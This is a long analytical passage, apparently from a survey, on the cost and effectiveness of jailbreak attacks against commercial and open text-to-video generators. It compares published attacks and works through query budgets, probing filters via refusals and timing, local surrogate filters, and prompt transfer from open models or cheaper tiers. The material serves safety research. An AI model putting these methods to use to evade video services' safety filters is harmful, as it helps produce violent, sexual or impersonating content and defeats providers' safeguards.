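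SceneSplit's results on Veo 2 are a good test of the independence assumption. One attempt per intent succeeded 42.7% of the time, so five independent attempts would reach 94% if the formula held. When Lee and colleagues generated a fresh set of scenes for each of five attempts, without using feedback, the success rate rose to only 46.4%. Some intents were probably nearly impossible to achieve, and the fresh attempts probably failed in similar ways, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The gain is surprisingly small given how often changing only the noise changed the outcome in tests by Cao and colleagues.

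Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Five attempts reached 60.9% when feedback from each failure guided the next attempt, because this feedback raises p. But the gains also level off, and eight guided attempts reached only 62.4%. Starting over with new scenes and the strategy library raised success further, to 73.6% after a second round of five attempts and 78.2% after a third.

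### Rounds take time, parallel clips take money

If a search that depends on feedback has R rounds of K clips, and each clip takes t minutes and costs c, the search costs up to RKc and takes at least Rt minutes, even if the service generates all the clips in a round at once.

If each clip takes three minutes and the clips in a round are generated in parallel, T2V-OptJail's 20 rounds take an hour. Generating its 120 clips one at a time would take six hours. Dropping the variants would leave one clip per round and cut the maximum bill from $84 to $14, but the search would still take an hour. Generating 50 clips per round would raise the maximum bill to $700 and save no time unless the search finished in fewer rounds.

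Attempts that don't depend on feedback can all run at once. As Feng and colleagues note, N independent attempts have the same chance of success in parallel as in sequence. An attacker who works in sequence may use fewer queries, however, by stopping at the first success. The table assumes three minutes per clip, a 20% chance of success per query and a limit of 20 queries, so the overall chance of success is 98.8% in every row.

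| How the attacker runs 20 queries | Average spend | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $3.46 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| In batches of five | $5.15 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All at once | $14.00 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Batches of five look like the best compromise for an attacker who is short of time, saving about ten minutes on average for an extra $1.69. Sending requests in parallel doesn't allow more queries within the same budget, because He and colleagues count every response in a batch as a separate call. A video service that charges by the second also bills for each clip.

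A large study is limited more by money than by time. Searches for different intents can run in parallel, so at 50 submissions a minute, T2V-OptJail's 84,000 queries would take 28 hours but still cost $58,800.

For a single intent, feedback is usually worth the extra time. SceneSplit's five fresh attempts could run at the same time and finish in three minutes, with a 46.4% success rate. Its five guided attempts have to run in sequence and would take up to 15 minutes, but their success rate is 60.9%. The guided search can also stop early, so the attacker often pays for fewer clips.

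## How much can an attacker learn without generating a video?

An attacker can learn a lot about a service's prompt filter from text alone, but much less about the video a prompt will produce. The attacker can send prompts to the service and note which ones it refuses, or run a moderation model, which flags harmful text, locally and assume that the service's filter flags the same prompts. BSB, Peng and colleagues' attack, uses the second method and adds a guess at what the video would show. It averaged 2.46 video queries per harmful intent on Veo 3.1, fewer than half of SceneSplit's 5.54 on Veo 2, although the two averages may not count failures the same way.

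### What a refusal reveals

A refusal comes from the filter the attacker has to pass, but it may contain little information. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which studies attacks on image generators, notes that a simple classifier may return only a pass or a rejection, while a moderator built on a language model can also return a written reason. Veo's support codes are more specific than a bare rejection but less detailed than a written reason. Google Cloud lists 12 categories, with separate codes for celebrities and third-party content. A celebrity code suggests that the filter objected to the person in the prompt rather than to what happens in the scene.

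Response times can also help an attacker work out which filter refused a prompt. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) reports response times for two of OpenAI's image models. DALL·E 2 refused 25 sensitive words within a quarter of a second but took longer to refuse altered spellings of them, which suggests a word list followed by a slower filter. DALL·E 3 made most of its refusals within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, after most successful images had arrived. Villa and colleagues attribute the late cluster to an output filter. On a video service, refusals before and after generation could be minutes apart, so an attacker could probably distinguish them even if the provider hid which filter was responsible.

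DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted an identical one, probably because a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it, and the rewrite varies. For 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the rewritten versions scored 64% lower for harmful content, on average, than the originals. Acceptance is therefore harder to interpret, because a prompt can pass after the service has softened it, and the attacker then learns little about how to get the original scene.

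An attacker learns nothing from the prompt filter about what the video will show, even if the filter is consistent. In *TempQ-Jail*'s tests, most queries from four of the attacks passed the filter but produced a safe video. Probing the filter also leaves a record of refusals on the attacker's account, even if the service doesn't charge for them.

### What a local model adds

An attacker can run a local moderation model on thousands of rewrites without querying the service or leaving a record with the provider. Many such models also return a score, which the service hides, so the attacker can see whether a failed rewrite came closer to passing. The weakness of this approach is that the local model may not agree with the service's filter.

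If the local model passes a prompt that the service refuses, the attacker loses one cheap query. If it blocks a prompt that the service would have accepted, the attacker unknowingly discards a usable candidate. Neither error directly wastes a clip, so a better copy of the prompt filter mainly reduces refusals and the resulting risk of suspension. To save money on clips, the attacker must predict what the video will show.

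### How closely the copies match

Villa and colleagues compared DALL·E 3's decisions with those of OpenAI's Moderation API, a public tool that rates text for harm, on 3,402 prompts in 27 languages. They were testing whether DALL·E 3 used the API as a filter, and concluded that it did not. Their counts also show how well the API would have worked as a stand-in for DALL·E 3's filter.

| | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 refused |
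|---|---|---|
| API flagged the prompt | 19 | 344 |
| API did not flag it | 1,731 | 1,308 |

The API and DALL·E 3 agreed on 61% of the prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 51% of all the prompts and 57% of those that the API had cleared, so screening with the API would have raised the pass rate by only about six percentage points. DALL·E 3 refused 95% of the prompts that the API flagged, but the API flagged only 21% of the prompts that DALL·E 3 refused. Some of the languages have little training text, which may have reduced the agreement. The API agreed with DALL·E 2 on 85% of a much smaller set of 84 prompts.

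An attacker can also train a local model to imitate a particular service. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to imitate the safety systems of three chat services, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees, not counting the cost of their four graphics cards.

The 92% rate measures agreement on a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, not how often the copy made the same decision on requests. The answers themselves differed more. On jailbreak prompts, a separate moderation model gave ChatGPT's answers a toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201, where lower is safer. On another set of adversarial prompts, the scores were closer, at 0.164 and 0.219. An attacker copying a chat service can also learn from whole answers, whereas a video service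 returns only an error or a clip.

Agreement on ordinary prompts probably overstates how useful a copy is to an attacker. A search keeps the prompts with the best local scores, including any that score well only because the local model is wrong about them. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested prompts from such a search. Their attack on image generators consults two local filters, a classifier and a language model, and never queries the target while building a prompt. On average, 62% of its prompts passed two other filters that the search had not consulted. The figure was 45% with only the local classifier and 55% with only the local language model. Each local filter worked best against targets of its own type, so an attacker who does not know which type a service uses has a good reason to consult both.

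Li and colleagues also tried six attacks on GPT-image-2, OpenAI's commercial image model, where getting past the prompt filter was easier than producing an unsafe image. Depending on the attack, 78% to 100% of the prompts passed the filter, but at most 22% produced an unsafe image on the first attempt. In one attack, all of the prompts passed, but none produced an unsafe image on the first attempt, according to one of the two automated judges.

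All of these measurements come from chat and image services, and no one seems to have published comparable ones for a video service's prompt filter. Cost alone does not explain the gap, because if half of 1,000 test prompts passed, the 500 clips would cost about $35 at Omni's lowest resolution and shortest duration.

### How BSB searches in text

BSB replaces a harmful prompt with descriptions of two harmless moments, one before the harmful event and one after it, and relies on the generator to fill in what happens between. It searches for a pair of descriptions that passes the filter and still leads to the intended event.

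It explores a tree in which each node is a pair of descriptions and each branch is a rewrite by a language model. To decide which branch to follow, it adds a bonus for neglected options to each branch's estimated value Q:

Q + 1.4 × √(ln N / n).

N is the number of visits to the parent node, and n is the number of times the search has tried this branch. After 20 visits to the parent, a branch tried twice gets a bonus of about 1.7, and one tried ten times gets about 0.8. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

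Each new pair receives a reward R, which BSB calculates without a video:

R = P × (0.5S + 0.5H).

| Term | How BSB calculates it | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 if Llama Guard 3, a local moderation model, passes both descriptions, otherwise 0 | The service's prompt filter |
| S | Similarity between the original prompt and a language model's guess at the missing event | A check that the clip matches the intent |
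| H | A language model's rating of how harmful the guessed event is | A check that the clip is harmful |

A pair that passes with a similarity of 0.8 and a harm rating of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.7. A pair with 0.9 on both gets zero if Llama Guard rejects either description, because P multiplies the rest. One mistaken rejection therefore rules out even a promising pair.

The reward favours pairs that imply a more harmful event but has no term for the output filter, which may be most likely to block the clips those pairs produce. It also assumes that the language model and the video generator will fill the gap in the same way. *The Price of Consistency* (2026), which attacks services that accept a picture along with the prompt, similarly uses local classifiers in place of the provider's input filters and a predicted caption in place of the video.

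BSB tests its guesses on a few real clips. Each stage runs up to 30 simulations, each of which adds and scores one new pair, but stops early once it has three good candidates. BSB then generates a video for each candidate, and a local model captions the clips so that BSB can score them the same way as the text. A refusal or a black clip scores zero. If no clip succeeds, the next stage starts from the best candidate. With three candidates per stage and at most three stages, an intent needs up to nine clips, which cost $6.30 at $0.70 each.

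The text search is cheap but not free, since each simulation may need three language-model calls to rewrite the pair, guess the event and rate the harm. If each call costs half a cent, as estimated earlier for a rewrite, a full stage costs $0.45 and three stages cost $1.35, almost as much as two ten-second clips. Text search looks less worthwhile when the attacker can generate cheap drafts, because one full stage costs about as much as six clips at $0.07 each.

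### Results on four services

Peng and colleagues tested 700 benchmark prompts, 50 from each of 14 categories. GPT-5 judged whether the clips were harmful, not whether they matched the original intent. Peng and colleagues also ran SceneSplit on the same services.

| Service | Fixed benchmark prompts | SceneSplit | BSB | BSB on public figures | BSB on copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% | 24% | 30% |
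| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% | 16% | 14% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% | 36% | 18% |
| Kling v1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% | 34% | 20% |

BSB beat the fixed prompts by 25 to 30 percentage points, partly because BSB can test up to nine clips, whereas the fixed prompts involve no search.

BSB's lead over SceneSplit is less certain. Lee and colleagues reported success rates for SceneSplit of 68.6% on Sora 2 and 78.6% on Kling, using 11 of the 14 categories. In Peng and colleagues' tests, SceneSplit averaged 61.1% on Sora 2 and 65.6% on Kling in those 11 categories, while BSB averaged 68.5% and 72.5%. BSB therefore beat SceneSplit in those tests, but it only matched Lee and colleagues' result on Sora 2 and fell short of it on Kling. The two papers used different judges and different samples of prompts, which could account for differences of this size.

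Public figures and copyright were difficult for every attack in the comparison. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator has to draw a recognisable face or logo, which is harder than showing a violent event. Text scoring is also weak here, because a language model's rating of a celebrity's description doesn't measure whether the video model can produce the likeness.

### What saves queries and what produces success

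Peng and colleagues removed one part of BSB at a time and repeated the test on Veo 3.1. The last column is the average number of video queries divided by the success rate, which equals the queries per success if the average includes failed intents.

| Version | ASR | Average video queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BSB | 69.6% | 2.46 | 3.5 |
| Without the before-and-after rewriting | 45.2% | 2.97 | 6.6 |
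| Greedy rewriting instead of tree search | 52.7% | 3.31 | 6.3 |
| Without video checks during the search | 60.4% | 5.28 | 8.7 |

The rewriting contributes most to success. Without it, BSB succeeded only six percentage points more often than the fixed prompts, despite its search and video checks. The average number of queries rose by only about half a query.

The video checks during the search save the most queries. When the search relied on text alone and used video only to test its final candidates, it needed more than twice as many clips, and its success rate fell by nine points. Peng and colleagues explain that pairs with high text scores often produced the wrong video, so the search kept returning to candidates that scored well only on text. At $0.70 per clip, video cost an average of $1.72 per intent with the checks and $3.70 without them.

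Replacing tree search with greedy rewriting, which follows the best option at each step, lowered the success rate by 17 points and added nearly one query. But running more than 30 simulations per stage of tree search brought little further improvement, and more text search cannot correct a score that mispredicts the video.

### Does 2.46 include the failures?

Peng and colleagues do not state whether their average query count covers all intents or only the successful ones. The nine-clip search limit allows a partial check. On Veo 3.1, 30.4% of intents failed. If every failed search had used all nine clips, the failures alone would contribute 2.74 queries to an average over all intents, which is more than the reported average of 2.46.

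So either the average leaves out failed intents or many failed searches stopped early. They may have stopped early, because a stage can end with fewer than three good candidates. Every success needs at least one clip, so the failures could have averaged at most 5.8. It's also unclear whether a refused prompt counts as a "video query". If it doesn't, the true number of queries is higher. *TempQ-Jail* avoids the ambiguity about failed searches by recording each one as one query more than the limit, and its retest of BSB on an open-weight model gives a much higher average.

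How much BSB appears to save depends on whether the average of 2.46 queries covers every intent or only the successful ones. If it covers every intent, each success takes about 3.5 queries and costs $2.47. If it covers only successes and each failure used nine clips, the average rises to 4.4 queries per intent and 6.4 per success, and each success costs $4.47.

Peng and colleagues' main results give success rates for the competing attacks but no query counts, so they don't show how many clips SceneSplit needed on the same prompts. The nearest figure is Lee and colleagues' average on Veo 2, which is about 7.1 attempts per success if it includes failures. BSB needs half as many queries as that under the favourable reading and about 10% fewer under the unfavourable one. The two attacks were tested on different versions of Veo with different prompts, so a 10% difference could easily disappear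 in a direct test.

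## Can image models or open video models stand in for a closed service?

Image models can reduce the number of clips an attacker needs to generate on a closed service, mainly when the service lets the user supply the opening frame. DIVA, an attack that prepares and screens that frame locally, succeeded 62% to 78% of the time on three commercial services with one query per harmful intent. The case for using open video models is weaker, because results on them poorly predict results on closed services, and the closest studies don't measure how often a prompt found on an open model works on a closed one.

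### When a surrogate pays

Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that works on the surrogate at an average cost of L, including failed tries, and then submits it to the service at a cost of c. If a fraction T of such prompts transfers, the attacker needs 1/T rounds on average and spends (L + c)/T. Searching on the service directly costs c/p, where p is the chance that a direct attempt succeeds. The surrogate is cheaper when

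(L + c)/T < c/p, which is the same as T > p × (1 + L/c).

If T is no higher than p, the surrogate loses money or at best breaks even, however cheap it is.

The table's values are invented for illustration. In this example, a direct attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and finding a prompt that works locally costs $1.50.

| | Clip costs $0.70 | Clip costs $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | $14.00 | $80.00 |
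| Surrogate, 10% of prompts transfer | $22.00 | $55.00 |
| Surrogate, 25% of prompts transfer | $8.80 | $22.00 |
| Transfer rate at which the costs are equal | 15.7% | 6.9% |

Even a mediocre surrogate is worth using when clips are expensive enough, but a surrogate has to be better when the direct attack already works well. SceneSplit needed about 7.1 attempts per success on Veo 2, so p was about 14%. At that success rate and $0.70 per clip, a $1.50 local search would save money only if the transfer rate were above 44%.

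Local tests aren't always cheap. In Delavande and colleagues' tests, the largest Wan 2.1 model took just over half an hour to generate a clip, which costs $1.56 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. That is more than twice the price of ten seconds on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. A clip from AnimateDiff would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but it has only 16 small frames. The open models most likely to resemble a commercial service are also the most expensive to run. However, the risk of suspension adds to c but not to L.

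### A shortcut from image attacks

Image and video generators both use a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide generation. Some attacks on image models search for a small change to the prompt that shifts those numbers as far as possible, without generating any images. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, tested whether this method works for video. Their study makes small changes to harmless prompts so that open models produce videos that no longer match the description or that barely move, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks.

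QueryFreeAdv, an image attack that adds five characters to the prompt, was adapted for video and run on four open video models. On ModelScope, it lowered the match between video and prompt by only 2.3 to 3.3 points, from 81.1. How far a prompt shifted the encoder's output had almost no relation to how much it changed the video. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for none, was 0.08 for one version of the attack and 0.01 for the other two.

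Their own method inserted a single word, chosen by generating a video for each of 64 candidates and keeping the most damaging one. The encoder's numbers moved about as much as they had with the shortcut, but the score fell by 25.1 points. With only eight videos, the score still fell by 11.9 points, more than three times the shortcut's best result. Eight clips would cost $5.60 at $0.70 each. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage a little, because the method chose the word using the same score that measured its success, and a lucky draw of the starting noise can make a word look more damaging than it is.

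The correlations come from one model, and all the prompts behind them had been optimised to shift the encoder's output, which leaves less variation to correlate. They also don't show whether a finished picture can predict a video. But the shortcut had an advantage in this test, because Li, Min and colleagues attacked the encoder that each video model actually uses. An attacker facing a closed service would have to guess which encoder that is.

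### Why DACA's results conflict

DACA, a 2023 attack on image generators, uses a language model to break a harmful scene into parts and describe them indirectly. Several video studies have used it for comparison, with very different results. Liu and colleagues tested it on Pika, Luma, Kling and Open-Sora. *TempQ-Jail* tested it on the open model CogVideoX-5B behind a text filter. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four open models that accept a starting image, using two sets of prompts.

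| Target | DACA's success rate |
|---|---|
| Pika, Luma and Kling | 7.3–14.6% |
| Open-Sora with added filters | 22.3% |
| CogVideoX-5B with a text filter, five queries | 55.4% |
| CogVideoX-5B with a text filter, ten queries | 72.9% |
| Four open models, ordinary photos and captions (COCO2017) | 11–46% |
| Four open models, risky scenarios (MM-SafetyBench) | 78–86% |

At ten queries, DACA had the highest success rate of the six existing attacks under *TempQ-Jail*'s strict definition of success, at 61.4%. Under the ordinary definition, T2V-OptJail had the highest rate, at 77.1%.

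The number of attempts may explain most of the gap between the commercial services and CogVideoX. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 12% to 15% per attempt would produce the scores at five and ten queries. Liu and colleagues found similar rates on the commercial services, where they appear to have judged one final prompt per intent.

The test on CogVideoX was also easier in other ways. It had no output filter, and the researchers dropped 20 of the 90 intents because at least one attack couldn't produce ten usable candidates for them. The remaining 70 included no public figures or copyrighted characters. Even so, 72.7% of DACA's queries passed the text filter but produced a safe video, so its main weakness on video was getting the model to show the intended scene.

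Every attack that Wang and colleagues tried on the risky scenarios scored at least 78%, so we can learn little about DACA from those scores. DACA's measured success rate also depended on the automated judge. On Wan with ordinary photos, it was 11% with one judge and 41% with another.

DACA did poorly on commercial services, which are the relevant targets for an attacker. In the same tests, it succeeded 7.3% of the time on Kling, compared with 29.3% for the benchmark's unmodified prompts, and it also did worse than those prompts on Pika, Luma and Open-Sora. In the formula, T was below p, so an attacker would have wasted money on queries by rewriting prompts this way, even if the rewriting itself were free. *Two Frames Matter* also ranks DACA below its own attack on four commercial services, one of them a later version of Kling.

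### Checking the first frame before buying the video

If a service accepts a starting image, an attacker can use an image model to make the first frame as well as to predict the result. The attacker can generate the picture for a few cents, inspect it and run it through local filters before submitting it, so the opening of the clip is known in advance. The attacker still has to find out whether the service accepts the picture and whether the rest of the clip develops as intended.

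A starting picture also makes the rest of the clip more predictable. *The Price of Consistency* tested this by having an open Wan model generate clips for each harmful intent ten times, with different noise each time. A video-understanding model described the clips, and the researchers measured how much the descriptions differed, with 0 meaning identical. The average difference was 0.57 with text alone and 0.27 with a picture. The picture also brought the descriptions closer to the original intent, reducing the distance from 0.59 to 0.48. With less variation between clips, an attacker wastes fewer queries on noise that happens to produce a poor result.

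DIVA, the attack in that paper, splits a harmful intent into a picture of the setting and text describing the motion. It prepares three pairs, scores them with local filters and a predicted caption, and submits only the best-scoring pair. The researchers tested 280 prompts on each of three services.

| Service | Benchmark's own prompts | SceneSplit | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 47.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
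| Hailuo 2.3 | 42.9% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Sora 2 | 41.4% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

Three pictures and a few language-model calls cost about $0.22 at the prices used earlier. At $0.70 per clip, averaged over the three services, DIVA would cost $1.28 per success, compared with $1.59 for the benchmark's own prompts. The saving is small because the benchmark's prompts already work on 44% of attempts.

The saving is much larger where plain prompts usually fail. On Hailuo, prompts about public figures succeeded 5% of the time as text and 70% with DIVA, which cuts the cost per success from $14 to $1.31. The category had only 20 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an improvement is plausible because a starting picture supplies the recognisable face that text-based attacks often failed to produce.

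About half of DIVA's advantage comes from the picture itself. On the open Wan model, the original prompts succeeded 57.6% of the time. Describing the picture in words and adding the motion text raised the success rate to 65.4%, and using the actual picture raised it to 73.7%. With an unrelated picture, the rate fell to 28.6%.

More local screening did not always help. When DIVA chose from five pairs instead of three, its success rate on the Wan model fell from 74% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the larger pool led it to choose pairs so well disguised that the harmful meaning was lost. But the Wan model had no provider's filter, so better disguise had no benefit. On a closed service, five candidates might do better than three.

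### Two more attacks on image-to-video models

*TempJail* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that prepares a harmless-looking picture and a neutral text locally, then sends both to the service. They tested it with 700 benchmark prompts on four closed services. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the attack succeeded in 65.5% of tests on PixVerse, 63.4% on Kling, 62.6% on Veo and 58.6% on Seedance. Human raters' averages were within half a percentage point of these. Sexual content was the hardest category, with success rates from 8.5% on Seedance to 34% on PixVerse.

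The services evidently check starting pictures, because the success rate fell to between 29% and 36% when Lu and colleagues left the harmful content of the picture undisguised. Even a picture that predicts the intended video perfectly is useless if the service rejects it, so the attacker has to give up some accuracy to get the picture accepted.

Between them, DIVA and TempJail succeeded on 59% to 78% of attempts across seven commercial services without querying the target service to find each prompt. This is the best evidence that local preparation can replace video queries.

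RunawayEvil doesn't save queries, though it is sometimes grouped with these attacks. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on 5,000 pictures with captions to choose a strategy for each input. The attack then edits the picture, writes a prompt, generates a video on the target and has a judge check it. If the attempt fails, the loop starts again. At $0.70 per clip, even one video for each training picture would cost $3,500.

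The attack's success rate averaged 87.6% on 200 ordinary photos with captions. All four target models are open, although the paper's abstract describes them as commercial. Feedback from finished videos contributed a lot. In tests on two of the models, a single attempt succeeded 41% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and judge. Ten steps without feedback reached 63% to 73%, and the full loop with feedback reached 82% to 92%. Generating the extra videos on an open model takes only computing time, but on a closed service the attacker would pay for each one.

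Lu and colleagues also ran RunawayEvil on their four closed services, in four categories of harm. It succeeded 35% to 50% of the time, compared with an average of 87.6% on open models. The two papers used different prompts and judges, so the services' defences may account for only part of the drop. Still, using the open-model average to predict the attack's success on these services would have produced a large overestimate.

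### Searching on an open video model

Cao and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks from two tests that other papers often confuse with them. In same-checkpoint optimization, the attacker searches for a prompt and measures its success on the same copy of a model. In cross-model transfer, the attacker finds the prompt on one model and tries it on another. An attacker who uses an open model to find prompts for a closed service needs those prompts to transfer to a black-box target.

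Cao and colleagues searched for prompts using the open model LTX-Video and tested the prompts they found only on that same checkpoint. They also tested four other open models, but with the benchmark's unmodified prompts, which succeeded on 29% to 46% of the harmful actions tested. They make no claim about black-box attacks.

Searching helped little even on the same model. The search tried six candidate prompts in each of two rounds and generated clips for each candidate from two seeds, the numbers that set the starting noise. On new seeds, the prompts it chose succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the unmodified prompts. When a target counted as a success if any of four new clips worked, the rates were 21.1% and 13.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

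With T at 7.5% and p at 5.3%, the search would save money only if L were below 42% of c, or $0.29 for a $0.70 clip. Each search generated at least 24 local clips, so each local clip could cost at most about a cent. This estimate is close to a best case because the surrogate and the target are the same model. However, Cao and colleagues focused on harm that unfolds over time, and prompts for other kinds of harm may transfer better.

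An early version of the experiment shows how a study could overestimate transfer. Scoring prompts on the same noise seed that the search had used to choose them gave a success rate of 46.7%, six times the rate on new seeds. The search had kept prompts that happened to work with that seed, which an attacker who doesn't control the noise on a closed service can't reuse.

### Do open models at least rank attacks correctly?

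Open models may overstate how often attacks succeed, and the results for SceneSplit suggest that they are also unreliable for choosing between attacks. In *The Price of Consistency*, SceneSplit beat the benchmark's own prompts by 17 to 18 percentage points on all three commercial services, but did worse than those prompts on four out of five open models.

| Open model | Benchmark's own prompts | SceneSplit |
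|---|---|---|
| Wan | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| CogVideoX | 67.7% | 63.1% |
| LTX-Video | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoCrafter | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Open-Sora | 59.4% | 48.0% |

The benchmark's prompts have identical scores on LTX-Video and Open-Sora in all 14 categories, so one set may be a copying error. SceneSplit still did worse on two of the other three models.

SceneSplit succeeded on 69% to 84% of prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests of commercial services, but an attacker who had tested it on these open models would probably have discarded it. Lee and colleagues attribute its weak results there to open models' trouble connecting separate scenes into one event. The lack of a filter probably matters too, because SceneSplit makes prompts less direct to get past filters, which has no benefit on a model without one.

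Open models are not much better for predicting which kinds of harm will succeed. For *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 392 pairs of a picture and a text, designed to look harmless separately but to produce a harmful video together. They ran the pairs on three open models and two commercial services, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was. The table shows the average scores for two of the open models and both services.

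| Category | CogVideoX (open) | Open-Sora-Plan (open) | Gen-3 Turbo (closed) | Kling (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 64.7 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Self-harm | 70.8 | 36.4 | 25.3 | 15.8 |
| Sexual content | 34.3 | 51.3 | 19.0 | 42.0 |
| Copyright | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| All ten categories | 44.5 | 33.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |

CogVideoX's score was about four times Kling's for violence but almost equal to it for copyright. Self-harm and violence scored highest on CogVideoX but were among the three lowest on Kling. Across all ten categories, the rank correlation between an open model and a commercial service ranges from −0.15 (CogVideoX and Kling) to 0.52 (Open-Sora-Plan and Gen-3 Turbo). With only ten categories, none of these is distinguishable from chance. The averages also don't show whether individual prompts transfer, which an attacker would most want to know.

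### How well would a cheaper tier have to predict?

A provider's own cheaper tier might be a better surrogate than an open model. Suppose it costs a fraction f of the full price and a direct attempt has the same chance p of success on both tiers. Finding a prompt that works on the cheap tier then costs fc/p on average. Putting this into the formula in place of L gives a simple rule: the cheap tier saves money when

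T > f + p.

The table applies the rule to Google's prices.

| Cheaper option | Fraction of full price | T needed if p is 5% | T needed if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni, three seconds at 360p instead of ten at 720p | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Veo 3.1 Lite instead of Standard | 12.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast instead of Standard | 25% | 30% | 45% |

These requirements are modest. A provider has good reason to use the same filters on all its tiers, and related models may interpret prompts in similar ways, so transfer rates above 30% seem plausible. But this is a guess, because none of the experiments described above measured transfer from a cheap tier to a more expensive one, or from an open video model to a closed service. A simple test would be to collect prompts that work on the first model, submit each one to the second, and compare their success rate with that of unscreened prompts.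 Unlike with an open model, the provider of a cheap tier sees every test and can suspend the account before the attacker moves on to the full-price model.

### Harm in motion

A still picture can show blood or a famous face, but some harmful events are visible only across a sequence of frames. Cao and colleagues prove that a checker can't detect this kind of harm if it scores each frame separately and uses the highest score. Shuffling the frames doesn't change their scores, so the checker has to treat a harmful clip and its harmless shuffled version alike. An attacker who judges frames one at a time can't detect this kind of harm either.

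They also tested this on 110 people, using 61 clips that a frame-by-frame filter had passed but an automated judge had rated harmful, mixed with 64 harmless ones. Each participant saw the material in only one form and rated how harmful it was. The table shows how often the ratings were high enough to count as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
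|---|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

One frame revealed very little, but eight stills were almost as informative as the video. An attacker could therefore probably depict such an event with a handful of generated pictures, although the study's stills came from a finished video. The generated pictures would show what the attacker wants, but not whether the video model will produce it. One picture may be enough for gore, but the study's clips were the hardest cases for still pictures because a frame-by-frame filter had already passed them.

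### The service's own filters

An attacker who tests on an open model has to add substitutes for the service's filters, and local text filters were already an imperfect match for those of image services. Starting pictures make the filters harder to match, because a service can check the picture and the text together. Ma and colleagues report that filters that check only one of the two failed about 80% of the time in seven categories of harm. DIVA's pairs passed a text filter 83.1% of the time, an image filter 77.6%, and a filter that checked both together 73.0%. An attacker who screens the picture and the text separately will therefore underestimate how often a service that checks them together refuses the pair.

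Output filters are harder to imitate. An attacker can run a local classifier on a clip from an open model, but the service will generate a different clip and check it with a different classifier. Finding out which filters a service has also takes queries. *SPARK* (2025), which tests an attack on three open and four commercial models, describes using 50 trial attacks to infer whether the commercial models filtered prompts, videos or both. At $0.70 per clip, 50 trials would cost up to $35. They can reveal that a filter exists, but an attacker would need many more to learn exactly what it blocks.

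Some systems also rewrite the prompt before generating the video, as DALL·E 3 does for images. The open model HunyuanVideo has a rewriting step, and Li, Min and colleagues think this step weakened their attack. Their inserted word lowered motion by 30 points on HunyuanVideo, compared with 42 to 63 points on the other three models. If a closed service rewrites prompts, the wording an attacker selected on an open model may not reach the generator.

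## Does ranking prompts in advance stretch a small budget?

Ranking probably helps a little. In the only test on a video model described here, it raised the success rate within five queries from 44.3% to 48.9%. The test covered only 70 harmful intents on one open model, so the gain could be due to chance. The query counts also exclude the 450 labelled examples used to train the ranking system.

*TempQ-Jail* tests this idea, starting from the fact that writing prompts is much cheaper than testing them. An attacker can easily write 40 prompts for one intent but may have the budget for only ten clips. A predictor that is too inaccurate to replace the video model might still help choose which ten to try.

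### How TempQ-Jail orders its candidates

For each intent, the attack generates ten general rewrites, ten prompts in the style of DACA, ten in the style of T2V-OptJail and ten that mix these approaches. A text encoder turns each prompt into 384 numbers. Five small neural networks, initialized with different random values, take only these numbers as input, with no images or video, and predict whether the prompt will pass the filter, whether the video will show harm and whether the harm will last.

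The attack combines the predictions into a score called utility:

U = P × (0.30S + 0.25R + 0.25T) + 0.10V.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Predicted chance of passing the prompt filter |
| S | Similarity in meaning between the candidate and the original intent |
| R | Predicted harm in the video |
| T | Predicted persistence of the harm over time |
| V | Disagreement among the five networks about R and T, measured as a variance |

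Suppose candidate A has a 90% chance of passing and scores 0.7 for similarity, 0.4 for harm and 0.4 for persistence. Ignoring V, its utility is 0.37. Candidate B has a 50% chance of passing and scores 0.8 for similarity, 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for persistence, so its utility is 0.33. A goes first, although B is much more likely to produce the intended video if it passes.

This happens partly because the formula adds S, R and T, while a real success requires all three. A prompt that stays close to the original wording can therefore score fairly well even if the networks predict a harmless video.

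The V term gives uncertain candidates a small bonus, at most about 0.03 if the predictions run from 0 to 1. The attack then adds random noise to every score so that tiny differences don't determine the order. The noise affects the order more than the bonus does. It would put B ahead of A about 41% of the time, and would reverse the order of two candidates whose scores differ by 0.1 about 27% of the time.

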